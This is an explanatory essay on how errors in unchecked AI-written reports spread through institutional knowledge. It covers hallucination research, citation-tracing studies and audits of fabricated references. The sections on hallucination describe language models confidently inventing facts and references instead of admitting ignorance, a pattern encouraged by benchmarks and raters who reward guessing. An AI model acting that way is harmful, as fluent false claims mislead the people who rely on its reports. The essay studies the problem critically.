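# How errors in unchecked AI-generated documents spread through institutional knowledge

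## How a claim in a document becomes something an institution knows

Institutional knowledge is the set of claims that an organisation or a field relies on without rechecking. These claims are held in documents, databases and habits. Examples include a hospital's dosing table, a law firm's old briefs, the background figures in a ministry's planning papers, and the facts that every article in some branch of science repeats in its introduction. Some of these claims are false, and the people who use them rarely have a quick way to tell which.

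Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now add to this store of institutional knowledge. They can produce a long, well-formatted report in minutes, and lawyers, doctors, consultants and officials use them to do so. Such a report is unchecked if nobody compares its claims with the underlying evidence before filing, publishing or reusing it. People wrote unchecked documents long before AI, and scholars disagree about how much has changed. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, the legal scholar Eldar Haber (2026) argued that AI errors contaminate institutional knowledge in a way that human errors did not. The opposing view is that these errors reflect ordinary carelessness with a new tool.

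### Why institutions take most claims on trust

Nobody could run an institution using only claims they had checked personally. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having evidence himself, including the link between smoking and lung cancer and the state of his carburettor. He argued that a person who tried to verify everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

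In Hardwig's account of this deference, person B can have good reason to believe a claim without any evidence for it, provided B has good reason to believe that person A has good reason to believe it. The chain can be longer, as when B relies on C, who vouches for A. But the extra links don't help establish the claim, and the chain is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence.

An unchecked AI document can break that last condition. An official who cites a colleague's report assumes that the colleague, or somebody the colleague read, looked at the evidence. If a language model composed the sentence from patterns in its training text and nobody looked, the chain may end nowhere, however many respectable documents it passes through. (If the model retrieved a real source and reported it correctly, the chain ends with that source's authors, and all is well.)

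Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, objects that scientists need not trust each other. They can merely rely on one another, acting on the assumption that a colleague can give well-founded information and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on a hitter in this sense while knowing that even the best hitters miss more often than they hit. For Machery, reliance is justified when the cues behind it actually indicate competence and intention. This requires less than Hardwig's account does, but an institution that cannot check a claim still has to judge it by cues such as the author's position, the presence of references or the care in the prose, and it can no longer judge well if those cues stop indicating competence and intention.

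### One claim, five steps

In an invented case, an analyst at a regional care authority has a language model write a report on falls in care homes. The 60-page report makes 200 factual claims, of which 10 are wrong. Its batch error rate, the fraction of claims that are wrong in the document or documents about to be checked, is 10/200, or 5 per cent. The report ends up in the authority's document store. One of the wrong claims is that bed sensors cut night-time falls by 30 per cent. The cited trial found a cut of 12 per cent, in only twelve homes, and its authors were cautious about the result.

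The claim begins when the model generates it. The trial report hedged its result, but the model's output is a flat sentence with a number in it. Readers also can't trace the claim back to the evidence unless the model worked from the report itself and kept a link to the passage.

The analyst then adopts the sentence by pasting it into the authority's template and putting a name on the cover. Haber stresses that professionals do this individually, often with consumer tools that no institution oversees. After that, a reader cannot tell that a machine wrote the sentence or whether the analyst doubted it.

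The analyst's manager then reviews the report for argument and tone, and perhaps looks up a few facts. Since 190 of the 200 claims are right, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a better than even chance of finding no errors. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a framework for studying AI errors, lists budget, volume, ambiguity and dependence on context among the reasons gatekeepers struggle to filter out subtle errors. The manager then approves the whole report, and that approval is taken to mean that somebody checked every claim.

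Filing the document removes more context. A document store typically holds a title, a date and a department, but it is much less likely to record where each claim came from, who or what produced it, and who checked it. For a while people remember that the sensor figure was a bit of a guess, but that knowledge is lost when they change jobs.

Finally, later documents repeat the claim. A budget paper cites the report for the 30 per cent figure, a training manual cites the budget paper, and a second AI-written report draws on both. More documents now support the claim without any new evidence for it, which is called amplification. Although nobody has lied, a reader who sees the figure in four places may reasonably think it is well confirmed, because nothing on the page shows that all four go back to one sentence.

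### Four kinds of error

The ten wrong claims may be wrong in different ways, and the work needed to find each one depends largely on how it is wrong. Suppose that the real trial found no change in fractures as well as 12 per cent fewer falls, and that the sensors cost £140 each.

| Kind of error | Definition | In the falls report | How a checker finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A reference to a source that does not exist | A reference to a 2021 follow-up trial that nobody ran | Lookup in a catalogue or index |
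| Quotation error | A reference to a real source that does not contain what the author cites it for | The real trial, cited for a 30 per cent cut in falls | Reading the source |
| Wrong fact or figure | A false statement whose fault does not lie in the citing | A price of £40 per sensor, with no reference | Lookup, if a reliable price list exists; otherwise going to the evidence |
| Misleading omission | True statements that leave out something that would change the reader's conclusion | The correct 12 per cent, with no mention of fractures | Reading the source, and sometimes sources missing from the report |

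If the trial paper had contained a misprint of 30 for 12 and the report had copied it faithfully, the figure would be wrong but would not be a quotation error, and reading the source would not expose it. Outdated information, which Haber treats as a separate category, falls under wrong facts here.

Fabricated citations get most of the publicity because they have publicly embarrassed lawyers and consultancies, and they are also the easiest errors to catch. A librarian can find out in minutes that a trial does not appear in any index. A failed search is strong evidence that the trial does not exist, though not quite proof, because indexes have gaps. But checking that every reference exists does not catch a report's quotation errors or omissions. Haber considers omissions among the most insidious errors because the text looks complete, and cites Hose and colleagues' classification of patient-safety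 risks from generative AI, in which omission was the most frequent error.

### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The three answers were different, specific and wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance.

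The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model picks them up. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the text mentions it once or never, the model has little basis for preferring the right date to the 364 wrong ones, yet predicting plausible text still means producing a date. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that

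hallucination rate ≳ fraction of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The proof treats the model as a classifier. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also be used to sort them into valid and invalid, based on whether each probability is above a threshold. The model's error rate when generating sentences is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them.

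Bibliographic references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, which this account does not easily explain. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, on web pages, CVs and other reference lists, so a model should be able to cite them correctly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors come from how models represent such facts, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

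Further training should then teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Developers select models on such scores. In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, their published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions. Accuracy also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the version with fewer errors lower. Human feedback can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people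 who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

Letting a model search the web or a document store reduces hallucinations but does not remove the incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, points out that the scoring still favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the definition. Haber calls hallucinations features and not bugs, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that they are inevitable, since a model can abstain. These positions are closer than they look because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I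 don't know."

Sources disagree about whether hallucinations are becoming more common. Haber, relying on a newspaper report from May 2025, holds that they increase as models improve. Kalai and colleagues, writing later, state that rates have fallen substantially since the early models. The later account looks more trustworthy, but it should only partly reassure an institution, because an organisation's reports on its own affairs are full of one-off details, where the theory predicts the most errors. Kalai and colleagues give the contents of town meeting notes as an example of such details.

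### Polish no longer signals care

Writing well about a difficult subject used to take time and knowledge, so readers could treat good prose as weak evidence that the author had taken care. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether that still holds in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). They collected about two million preprints, papers posted before peer review, and used a statistical detector to identify abstracts with signs of AI writing. They scored each text's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. For preprints posted since 2023, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality.

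More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, but AI-assisted papers tended to do worse the more complex their prose was. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Authors who took up AI also posted 36 to 60 per cent more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the archive. Reviewers therefore had more papers to assess at the same time as complex writing became a less reliable sign of quality.

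The study is observational, covers old models, and measures publication rather than the number of false claims. Its detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily rework AI-generated text, so the reversal may mainly describe people who changed it little, who are probably the most likely to file an unchecked document. In Machery's terms, a reader who relies on a report because it reads well is relying on a cue that no longer indicates competence.

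### A new problem or an old one

Haber argues that professional institutions designed their checks for human authors, who needed effort to write fluently and format correctly. AI produces fluent, correctly formatted text without that effort. An error in such text enters through individual users, gains standing from review and publication, and spreads by reuse until nobody can distinguish it from legitimate knowledge. Haber calls this the Invisible Ripple Effect. It differs from an information cascade, the well-studied process in which people drop their own judgement because they see others choosing the same thing. In Haber's version, the first user defers to the text before anybody else has endorsed it.

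Haber also presents the opposing argument that professionals have always made mistakes, through incompetence, negligence or intent, and that AI may improve their work on balance even if it sometimes hallucinates. The falls report gives this view some support, because only the first of its five steps depended on AI. If a tired analyst had typed 30 instead of 12, the review, filing and repetition would have gone the same way.

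Shao argues that human errors are scattered: one lawyer misquotes a case, another misreads a statute, and colleagues usually catch each mistake locally. A single model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers in many firms, and when it turns up independently in several places, it looks like consensus. He also argues that users miss these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to overestimate the reliability of machines, but he cautions that researchers still need to test empirically how persuasive fluent hallucinations are.

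The evidence on how often models repeat the same error is mixed. Haber cites a study of AI-written code by Spracklen and colleagues in which 43 per cent of invented software package names recurred consistently when the researchers repeated the query. But when Kalai and colleagues asked one model for the same person's birthday three times, they got three different wrong dates. Errors that vary like this would be as scattered as human ones.

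Haber concedes that the effect is hard to prove, since every documented case is one that somebody caught, and he offers no method for detecting it. He says a ripple differs from an ordinary mistake in that it persists and institutions take it up. If he is right, the same false claims should appear in documents by unconnected authors and last longer than comparable human errors. If AI errors are ordinary carelessness, they should be scattered, and existing checks should catch about the same share of errors as before, though there would be many more documents to check.

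## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

Haber offers no method for detecting an error that has spread, but citation researchers already had one over a decade before ChatGPT. They collect the documents that state a single claim, then follow the references back until they reach evidence or the references run out. Two studies do this thoroughly. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a belief about a muscle disease through the medical literature. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two figures about irrigation through half a century of science and policy documents, nearly all of them older than AI writing tools.

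### Four steps

The tracer begins by writing down the exact claim, including the quantity, the population and the degree of certainty. In the invented falls report, the claim is that bed sensors cut night-time falls in care homes by 30 per cent. "Sensors reduce falls" is a different claim and may have a different trail. Small changes in wording matter a good deal. Puy and colleagues found authors who wrote that irrigated land grows 40 per cent of the world's food, citing a source whose figure was for calories. Others confused the water farmers withdraw with the water they consume. Some of the water withdrawn flows back to rivers and aquifers, so 70 per cent of consumption would mean a much worse shortage than 70 per cent of withdrawals.

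Next, the tracer lists every document that states the claim. Because authors word the same claim in many ways, Puy and colleagues searched full texts for groups of words such as "irrigation", "water", "global" and "70", allowing up to 25 words between them, and checked each hit. About 70 per cent of the hits for the water claim contained that claim, compared with only 20 per cent for the food claim.

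The tracer then looks up the reference each document gives for the claim, adds the cited document to the list, and repeats this for the cited document. Only references attached to the claim itself count, since even a long bibliography may contain nothing about it.

Every citation trail that does not loop back on itself ends at a document that either cites no source for the claim or is unobtainable. The last step is to classify these endpoints.

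| Endpoint | What the tracer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Primary data | The author measured or calculated the figure | The claim has a root, and somebody can now judge the evidence |
| No source given | The author states the claim without data or a reference | The author may have had evidence, but readers cannot check it |
| Claim absent | The document exists but does not contain the claim | Somebody made a quotation error on the last link |
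| Inaccessible | The tracer cannot obtain the document | The trail stays open, and the tracer reports it separately |

The sensor figure in the training manual traces back to the budget paper, then to the falls report, and finally to the trial. The trial contains primary data but does not support the figure, because it found a 12 per cent cut in falls. Someone who had written down the claim only as "sensors reduce falls" would have reached the same trial and marked the claim as supported.

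Neither study had a category for a source that does not exist. Anyone tracing claims in AI-written documents should add one, because putting fabricated citations under "inaccessible" would hide them among old books and lost reports.

### A belief about muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many specialists accepted that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, chose to study this belief because it was guiding research and treatment trials. He found 242 papers that addressed it, linked by 675 citations, and compared the citing sentences with the cited papers. A second investigator checked the text extracted from 17 per cent of the papers.

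Only ten papers reported experiments that tested the claim directly. Four supported it, but all came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands.

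Most later authors cited only the supportive experiments. Greenberg calls this systematic neglect of conflicting papers citation bias. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to primary data, and the six critical papers received the other 6 per cent. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain the gap, because the laboratory that produced the supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every author who made the claim also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers became authorities by the same network measure that had picked out the supportive ones.

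Amplification increased the imbalance in Greenberg's network, as researchers cited papers that contained no data on the claim, mostly reviews and experiments on animals or cell cultures. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Citation paths, the routes a reader can follow through references from one paper to another, grew 777-fold, to 220,553.

Paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers cite one review, and the review cites ten earlier papers, there are 20 citations but 120 paths, because the review also links each of the ten later papers to each of the ten earlier ones. In the amyloid network, 63 per cent of all paths ran through one review, and 95 per cent ran through four reviews by a single research group. A reader could follow thousands of these paths and keep arriving at the same few experiments.

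Greenberg's third distortion, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. In one of them, authors cited real findings but changed their meaning. For example, researchers in one study found the relevant proteins in only two of five patients, and only in a few fibres. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

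Other authors presented a hypothesis as fact. One research team had written that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them when stating without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given for the idea that amyloid comes first, nine led to papers with nothing on the order of events, which Greenberg calls dead-end citations. Authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers, which gave readers the impression that methods and data had been published.

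Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals that discussed the claim and had won funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Eight contained citation bias or invention. In one, the applicants justified their project by stating as fact that amyloid accumulates early, citing one paper that offered this as a hypothesis and another that called it likely.

Greenberg did no experiments on whether amyloid injures muscle, and he studied a single belief that he had picked himself. His results show that the field's confidence went well beyond its data, but not how many other medical beliefs have the same history.

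### Two figures about irrigation

Puy and colleagues applied the method to a larger literature. Scientists and officials often write that irrigated agriculture produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and takes 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw, usually in an opening paragraph to explain why their study matters. The researchers collected 3,693 documents that either stated one or both figures or were cited as a source for them.

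In each of the two networks, about 30 per cent of the documents were endpoints. Only about 1.5 per cent of the endpoints, fewer than 20 documents, contained original data, so the number of endpoints makes it look as if far more people had confirmed the figures independently than actually had.

The University of Birmingham's press release for the study, *Widely cited stat on global water and food security ‘hearsay’ and fragile*, misstated the 1.5 per cent figure. It described the figure as the share of documents "citing these statistics" that contain original data, but Puy and colleagues had measured it only among the documents that others cited as sources. As a share of all the documents, it would be under half a per cent. The slip does little harm, but it happened one step from the original paper, at the researchers' own university.

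For the food figure, 40 per cent of citation paths ended in documents that did not contain it, and another 40 per cent in documents that stated it without data or a reference. For the water figure, both shares were 30 per cent. Together, these shares give the headline result that 60 to 80 per cent of paths end without data. A further 11 per cent ended in documents the researchers could not obtain.

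These percentages are less exact than they look, because the paper uses two ways of counting. In the main text, a path is any sequence of citations that connects documents, so if A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. The formula in the methods section instead gives the share of documents from which a reader can reach an endpoint that has no data. If C has no data, that share is two out of three.

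The formula adds the two shares, so it counts a document twice if it cites both a dead end and an unsourced statement. If the 80 per cent comes from this formula, some documents must have been counted twice, because about 30 per cent of the documents are endpoints and only the other 70 per cent can lead to other documents. A document may also lead to data through one reference and to a dead end through another. The result is good evidence that much of this literature is badly sourced, but anyone who repeats the exercise should choose one way of counting in advance.

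The most cited sources were mostly no better supported than the rest. Ten of them attracted about 20 per cent of all direct citations, but the only ones with primary data were databases run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). At least six documents cited a 2014 UN water report for the 40 per cent figure, which the report does not contain. The oldest primary source that Puy and colleagues found for the figure was a 1974 Russian book by M. I. L'vovich, who estimated that irrigation would have to supply 40 per cent of the world's grain by 2000. This estimate was a forecast and covered only grain. Only one document in the network cites the book, so it probably did little to spread the figure.

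Puy and colleagues also looked for the hardening of uncertain claims into facts that Greenberg had described, and found it in 9 per cent of the citation paths. Some authors turned "approximately 70 per cent" into "70 per cent", which is fairly harmless, while others reported only one end of a range such as 40 to 45 per cent. But in about 8 per cent of paths, authors added a hedge that their source did not have. Repetition can therefore make a claim sound more or less certain, so a tracer has to compare the wording at every link.

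### Badly sourced but roughly right

A claim can have no traceable root and still be close to the truth. Puy and colleagues tested this by recalculating both figures from the available datasets and models, running many simulations to cover the range of plausible inputs. For grain, the calculation was

irrigated share = (irrigated yield × irrigated area) ÷ (irrigated yield × irrigated area + other yield × other area).

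Most of the uncertainty comes from the area of farmland without irrigation, which ranges from 700 to 1,600 million hectares across datasets. Suppose 350 million irrigated hectares yield 4.5 tonnes of wheat each, and other land yields 3.5 tonnes per hectare. Irrigated land's share of production is then 39 per cent if there are 700 million hectares of other land, but 22 per cent if there are 1,600 million.

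Across all the simulations, irrigation's share of wheat and maize production ranged from 18 to 50 per cent, and four-fifths of the results were below 40 per cent. Its share of water withdrawals ranged from 45 to 90 per cent, with the middle 95 per cent of results between 70 and 85. The familiar food figure is therefore possible but probably too high, at least for these two grains, and the familiar water figure is roughly right or somewhat low. Puy and colleagues think even these ranges are too narrow, because the models leave out some sources of error.

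Deleting every claim that can't be traced to original evidence would have removed the 70 per cent figure, which is a fair approximation. An institution would do better to record "no evidence found" separately from "false", and to look for new evidence if anything important depends on the claim. A well-sourced claim can also be wrong if the original study was poor.

### How often human authors misquote their sources

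Tracing every reference takes a lot of work, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how often cited sources don't support the claims attached to them. The best baseline for human writers comes from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared medical authors' claims with the sources cited for them. A "quotation" in this field is any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Of 32,074 quotations, an estimated 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way and 8.0 per cent were seriously wrong.

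A serious error misrepresents the source. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives the example of a paper which stated that its subjects' average blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The paper cited a study of lead poisoning in rats, in which kidney failure had persisted after blood lead had fallen to normal. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas's total also includes cases where an author cites a review for someone else's finding, which is bad practice but may leave the claim accurate.

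The error rate has stayed level since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s, including in the last decade covered, despite repeated warnings and advice to authors. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all of them predate chatbots. An AI-written report in which one reference in twelve seriously misrepresents its source would be about as accurate in this respect as the average medical paper.

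Studies of quotation errors differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. Part of the variation comes from whether the rate is calculated per reference or per quotation. Authors often use the same reference more than once, about 1.56 times on average in the studies that counted. At that average, 25 wrong quotations in a paper with 100 references give an error rate of 25 per cent per reference but 16 per cent per quotation. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of their studies, and those studies had a lower average error rate than the others (12.7 against 21.5 per cent). Mogull made a similar correction, left out citations of reviews for other people's findings, and arrived at 14.5 per cent. Most of the evidence comes from journal articles, so it may not apply to consultancy reports or planning papers.

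Some authors cite a paper for the opposite of what it argues. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. Of these articles, 468 treated the effect as real and only 40 rejected it. By their case-by-case counts, 404 of the 468 cited the critique as if it supported the effect.

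Letrud and Hernes think the main reason is that authors had not read or had not understood what they cited. A mathematical model of copied misprints gives another way to estimate how many authors copy references without reading them. Letrud and Hernes's sample can't include readers whom the critiques persuaded to stop mentioning the effect, so it does not prove that the critiques failed. But it does show that software that only counts citations would record hundreds of endorsements for papers written to refute the idea, so somebody has to read the citing sentence as well as the source. Citations of retracted papers need the same check, because they may be either warnings or mistakes.

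### Sources that support each other

Some claims cannot be traced to evidence because of circular sourcing, in which one document supplies the claim to a second, and somebody then cites the second as evidence for the first. Wikipedia has produced several examples. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes one, which involved a hoax about the inventor of the toaster.

In February 2012 a lecturer warned a university class against using Wikipedia as a source. In response, one student, Alex, edited the article on toasters to say that Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, had invented the device in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters's toaster among Britain's life-changing inventions. A year later Alex wrote a Wikipedia article about the supposed inventor and kept adding details. When newspapers and other outlets repeated the details, he cited their stories as references.

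More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. The Bank of England included him in a list of 989 possible figures for its £50 note and dropped him only after further checks. The hoax lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old noticed that the inventor's photograph looked edited and posted about it on an online forum. Wikipedia editors nominated the article for deletion within a day.

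The four-step method can miss a circle like this one. A journalist who takes a fact from Wikipedia may not say so, and a tracer who follows the Wikipedia article's references to the newspaper story will then classify it as "no source given". Checking dates is more useful here. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each article, so a tracer can find when a claim first appeared there and look for earlier statements of it. No earlier statement about MacMasters could exist, whereas a real inventor of 1893 would probably have left a patent, an advertisement or a mention in a newspaper.

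An organisation can create the same kind of circle without a prankster. If a language model searches the document store while drafting a report, it may take a claim from an earlier AI-written report. A later edition of that earlier report may then cite the new one.

### Signs that a claim has no root

The clearest sign that a claim lacks evidence is that nobody can name a person or team who measured what it describes, however many documents state it. Someone tracing the claim can often discover this in an hour by following only the three or four most cited sources. In the irrigation network, this would have exposed the problem quickly because so few of the leading sources had data.

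A figure is also suspect if it stays the same while the quantity it measures changes. Authors have repeated the irrigation figures for decades, despite large changes in farming and population. Many of them cite an FAO database for the food figure. That database has grain data for only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and most of the values are old ones carried forward since 1995.

Wording can also be evidence of copying. Puy and colleagues found that some documents gave 70 per cent as the minimum that irrigation could take, and others gave it as the maximum. When authors agree on a number but disagree about what it measures, or whether it is a minimum, maximum or average, they have probably copied it without its context.

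A claim is also suspect when many of its citation trails pass through a few documents by the same people, as in the amyloid network, or when the earliest statement of a historical claim dates from long after the event. A complete absence of dissent is a weaker warning sign, because nobody disputes well-established facts either.

None of these signs proves that a claim lacks support. Puy and colleagues allowed that good evidence for the irrigation figures might have circulated informally, outside the citations. This must be common in organisations, where people share a lot by word of mouth, so it is worth asking whoever wrote the oldest document where the figure came from. If a language model produced the figure and nobody kept the model's source material, the claim can't be traced any further, and the organisation needs new evidence before relying on it.

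## Measuring how many errors AI-generated documents bring in

Tracing a claim shows whether it has an original source. An organisation that files hundreds of AI-written documents also needs to know what share of their claims are already wrong when they are filed. Measuring this batch error rate usually means comparing each claim with its evidence by hand. Checking that references exist is an exception, because a computer can quickly look up their titles in a database. Researchers have therefore counted fabricated citations across millions of scientific papers, but they have tested far fewer documents to see whether real sources support the claims that cite them.

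### Counting references that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science and law) and PubMed Central, or PMC (biomedical journal articles).

A reference may be real even if its title can't be found, because databases have gaps, software garbles titles, and authors made mistakes long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how many more references failed to match than before language models came into wide use, without trying to identify which ones were fabricated.

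The researchers' software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 per cent of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent. Re-extracting badly parsed titles reduced it to 1.54 per cent. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and counted those that still had no match.

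The unmatched share held fairly steady until late 2022, which gave a baseline for ordinary errors and gaps. The estimate is the excess over that baseline:

fabricated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023.

If 1.0 per cent of an archive's references matched nothing before 2023 and 1.4 per cent match nothing now, the estimated fabricated share is 0.4 per cent. That is 400 in every 100,000 references, though nobody can tell which 400 of the 1,400 unmatched references are fabricated.

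| Archive | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming these trends continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC, where they checked a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

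The method assumes that nothing else, such as slow indexing of new papers, pushed up the unmatched share after 2022. But fields and individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which would be unlikely if slow indexing were the main cause. Other limitations probably lower the estimate. The method misses real titles with invented authors, and the Google Scholar step accepts any title that several papers already cite, so a fabricated reference can drop out of the count once enough papers have copied it.

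Most of the affected papers look sound. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many papers contain a few fabricated references each, probably because authors accept a mix of real and invented suggestions without checking them all.

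This is less clear when counting references instead of papers, since one bad paper can contain dozens of unmatched references. On SSRN, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. If those papers have reference lists of normal length, they could account for about half of the archive's excess unmatched references.

Existing checks stop few fabricated references. arXiv's moderators do not set out to check reference lists. By August 2025, the manuscripts they rejected had several times the fabrication rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of fabricated references were still in accepted manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. The true figure may be lower,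 because some unmatched references are real but obscure works that editors had no reason to remove.

Fabricated references are also appearing in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works that other papers cite even if it cannot find them. The number of entries for nonexistent works has risen steeply since 2024. Someone who looks up a suspicious reference may find such an entry and take it as proof that the paper exists.

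### Why another audit found far fewer

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited about as many papers and found only 4,046 fabricated references, in 2,810 papers. It published the results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 2.5 million PMC articles from January 2023 to February 2026. For each reference, the software retrieved the publication registered under the attached identifier and compared its title with the cited one. If the titles differed by more than formatting, the software searched four databases for the cited title. It classed a title found in none of them as fabricated, and one found under another identifier as an ordinary error. The system's precision was 91 per cent, so roughly one in eleven of the references it classed as fabricated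 probably was not.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total number of references as 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PMC in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found there in over three years, so covering more archives does not explain the difference. PMC papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 per cent means roughly 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. This is about 27 times the 51 per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025.

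The audit's reliance on identifiers probably explains most of the gap. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23 per cent. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch it only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. If a little over 1 per cent of the excluded references were fabricated, they would account for the whole gap.

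The two studies also count different things. Topaz's team counted individual references that remained after several filters to remove false alarms, whereas Zhao and colleagues' excess includes anything that raised the share of unmatched references. Topaz's 4,046 is best read as a minimum, and Zhao's 146,932 as an estimate of the total that could be too high or too low. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the methods and notes that neither study proves that a language model produced any particular reference. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent references. But both studies found a steep rise from 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

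### From the model to the printed paper

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references and how many invalid references are published. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, 10 to 30 at a time, and obtained about 332,000 that their software could read. They counted a reference as invalid if they could find no title at least 90 per cent similar to its title.

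The share of references that were invalid ranged from 14 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 22 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 51 per cent. References to newer publications were invalid most often, at 99 per cent for those dated 2025 compared with 28 per cent for those dated 2000. This fits the theory that models invent most where their training text contains the least relevant information.

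Xu and colleagues also repeated their benchmark's prompts and found that real references recurred much more often than invented ones. This suggests that most fabricated references will be scattered, as human errors are, although Shao argues that one model can give the same invented source to many users.

These rates are weak evidence of how many errors a researcher with a good search tool would get. Xu and colleagues switched on web search for some prompts and found no consistent benefit, but they reached the models through another company's service, which may not have run the developers' full search tools. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, used the developers' own tools. They gave three models the title and author names for each of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models filled in 84 per cent of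 the fields correctly, but only 51 per cent of the entries had no mistakes. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, so the models were apparently still relying on memory.

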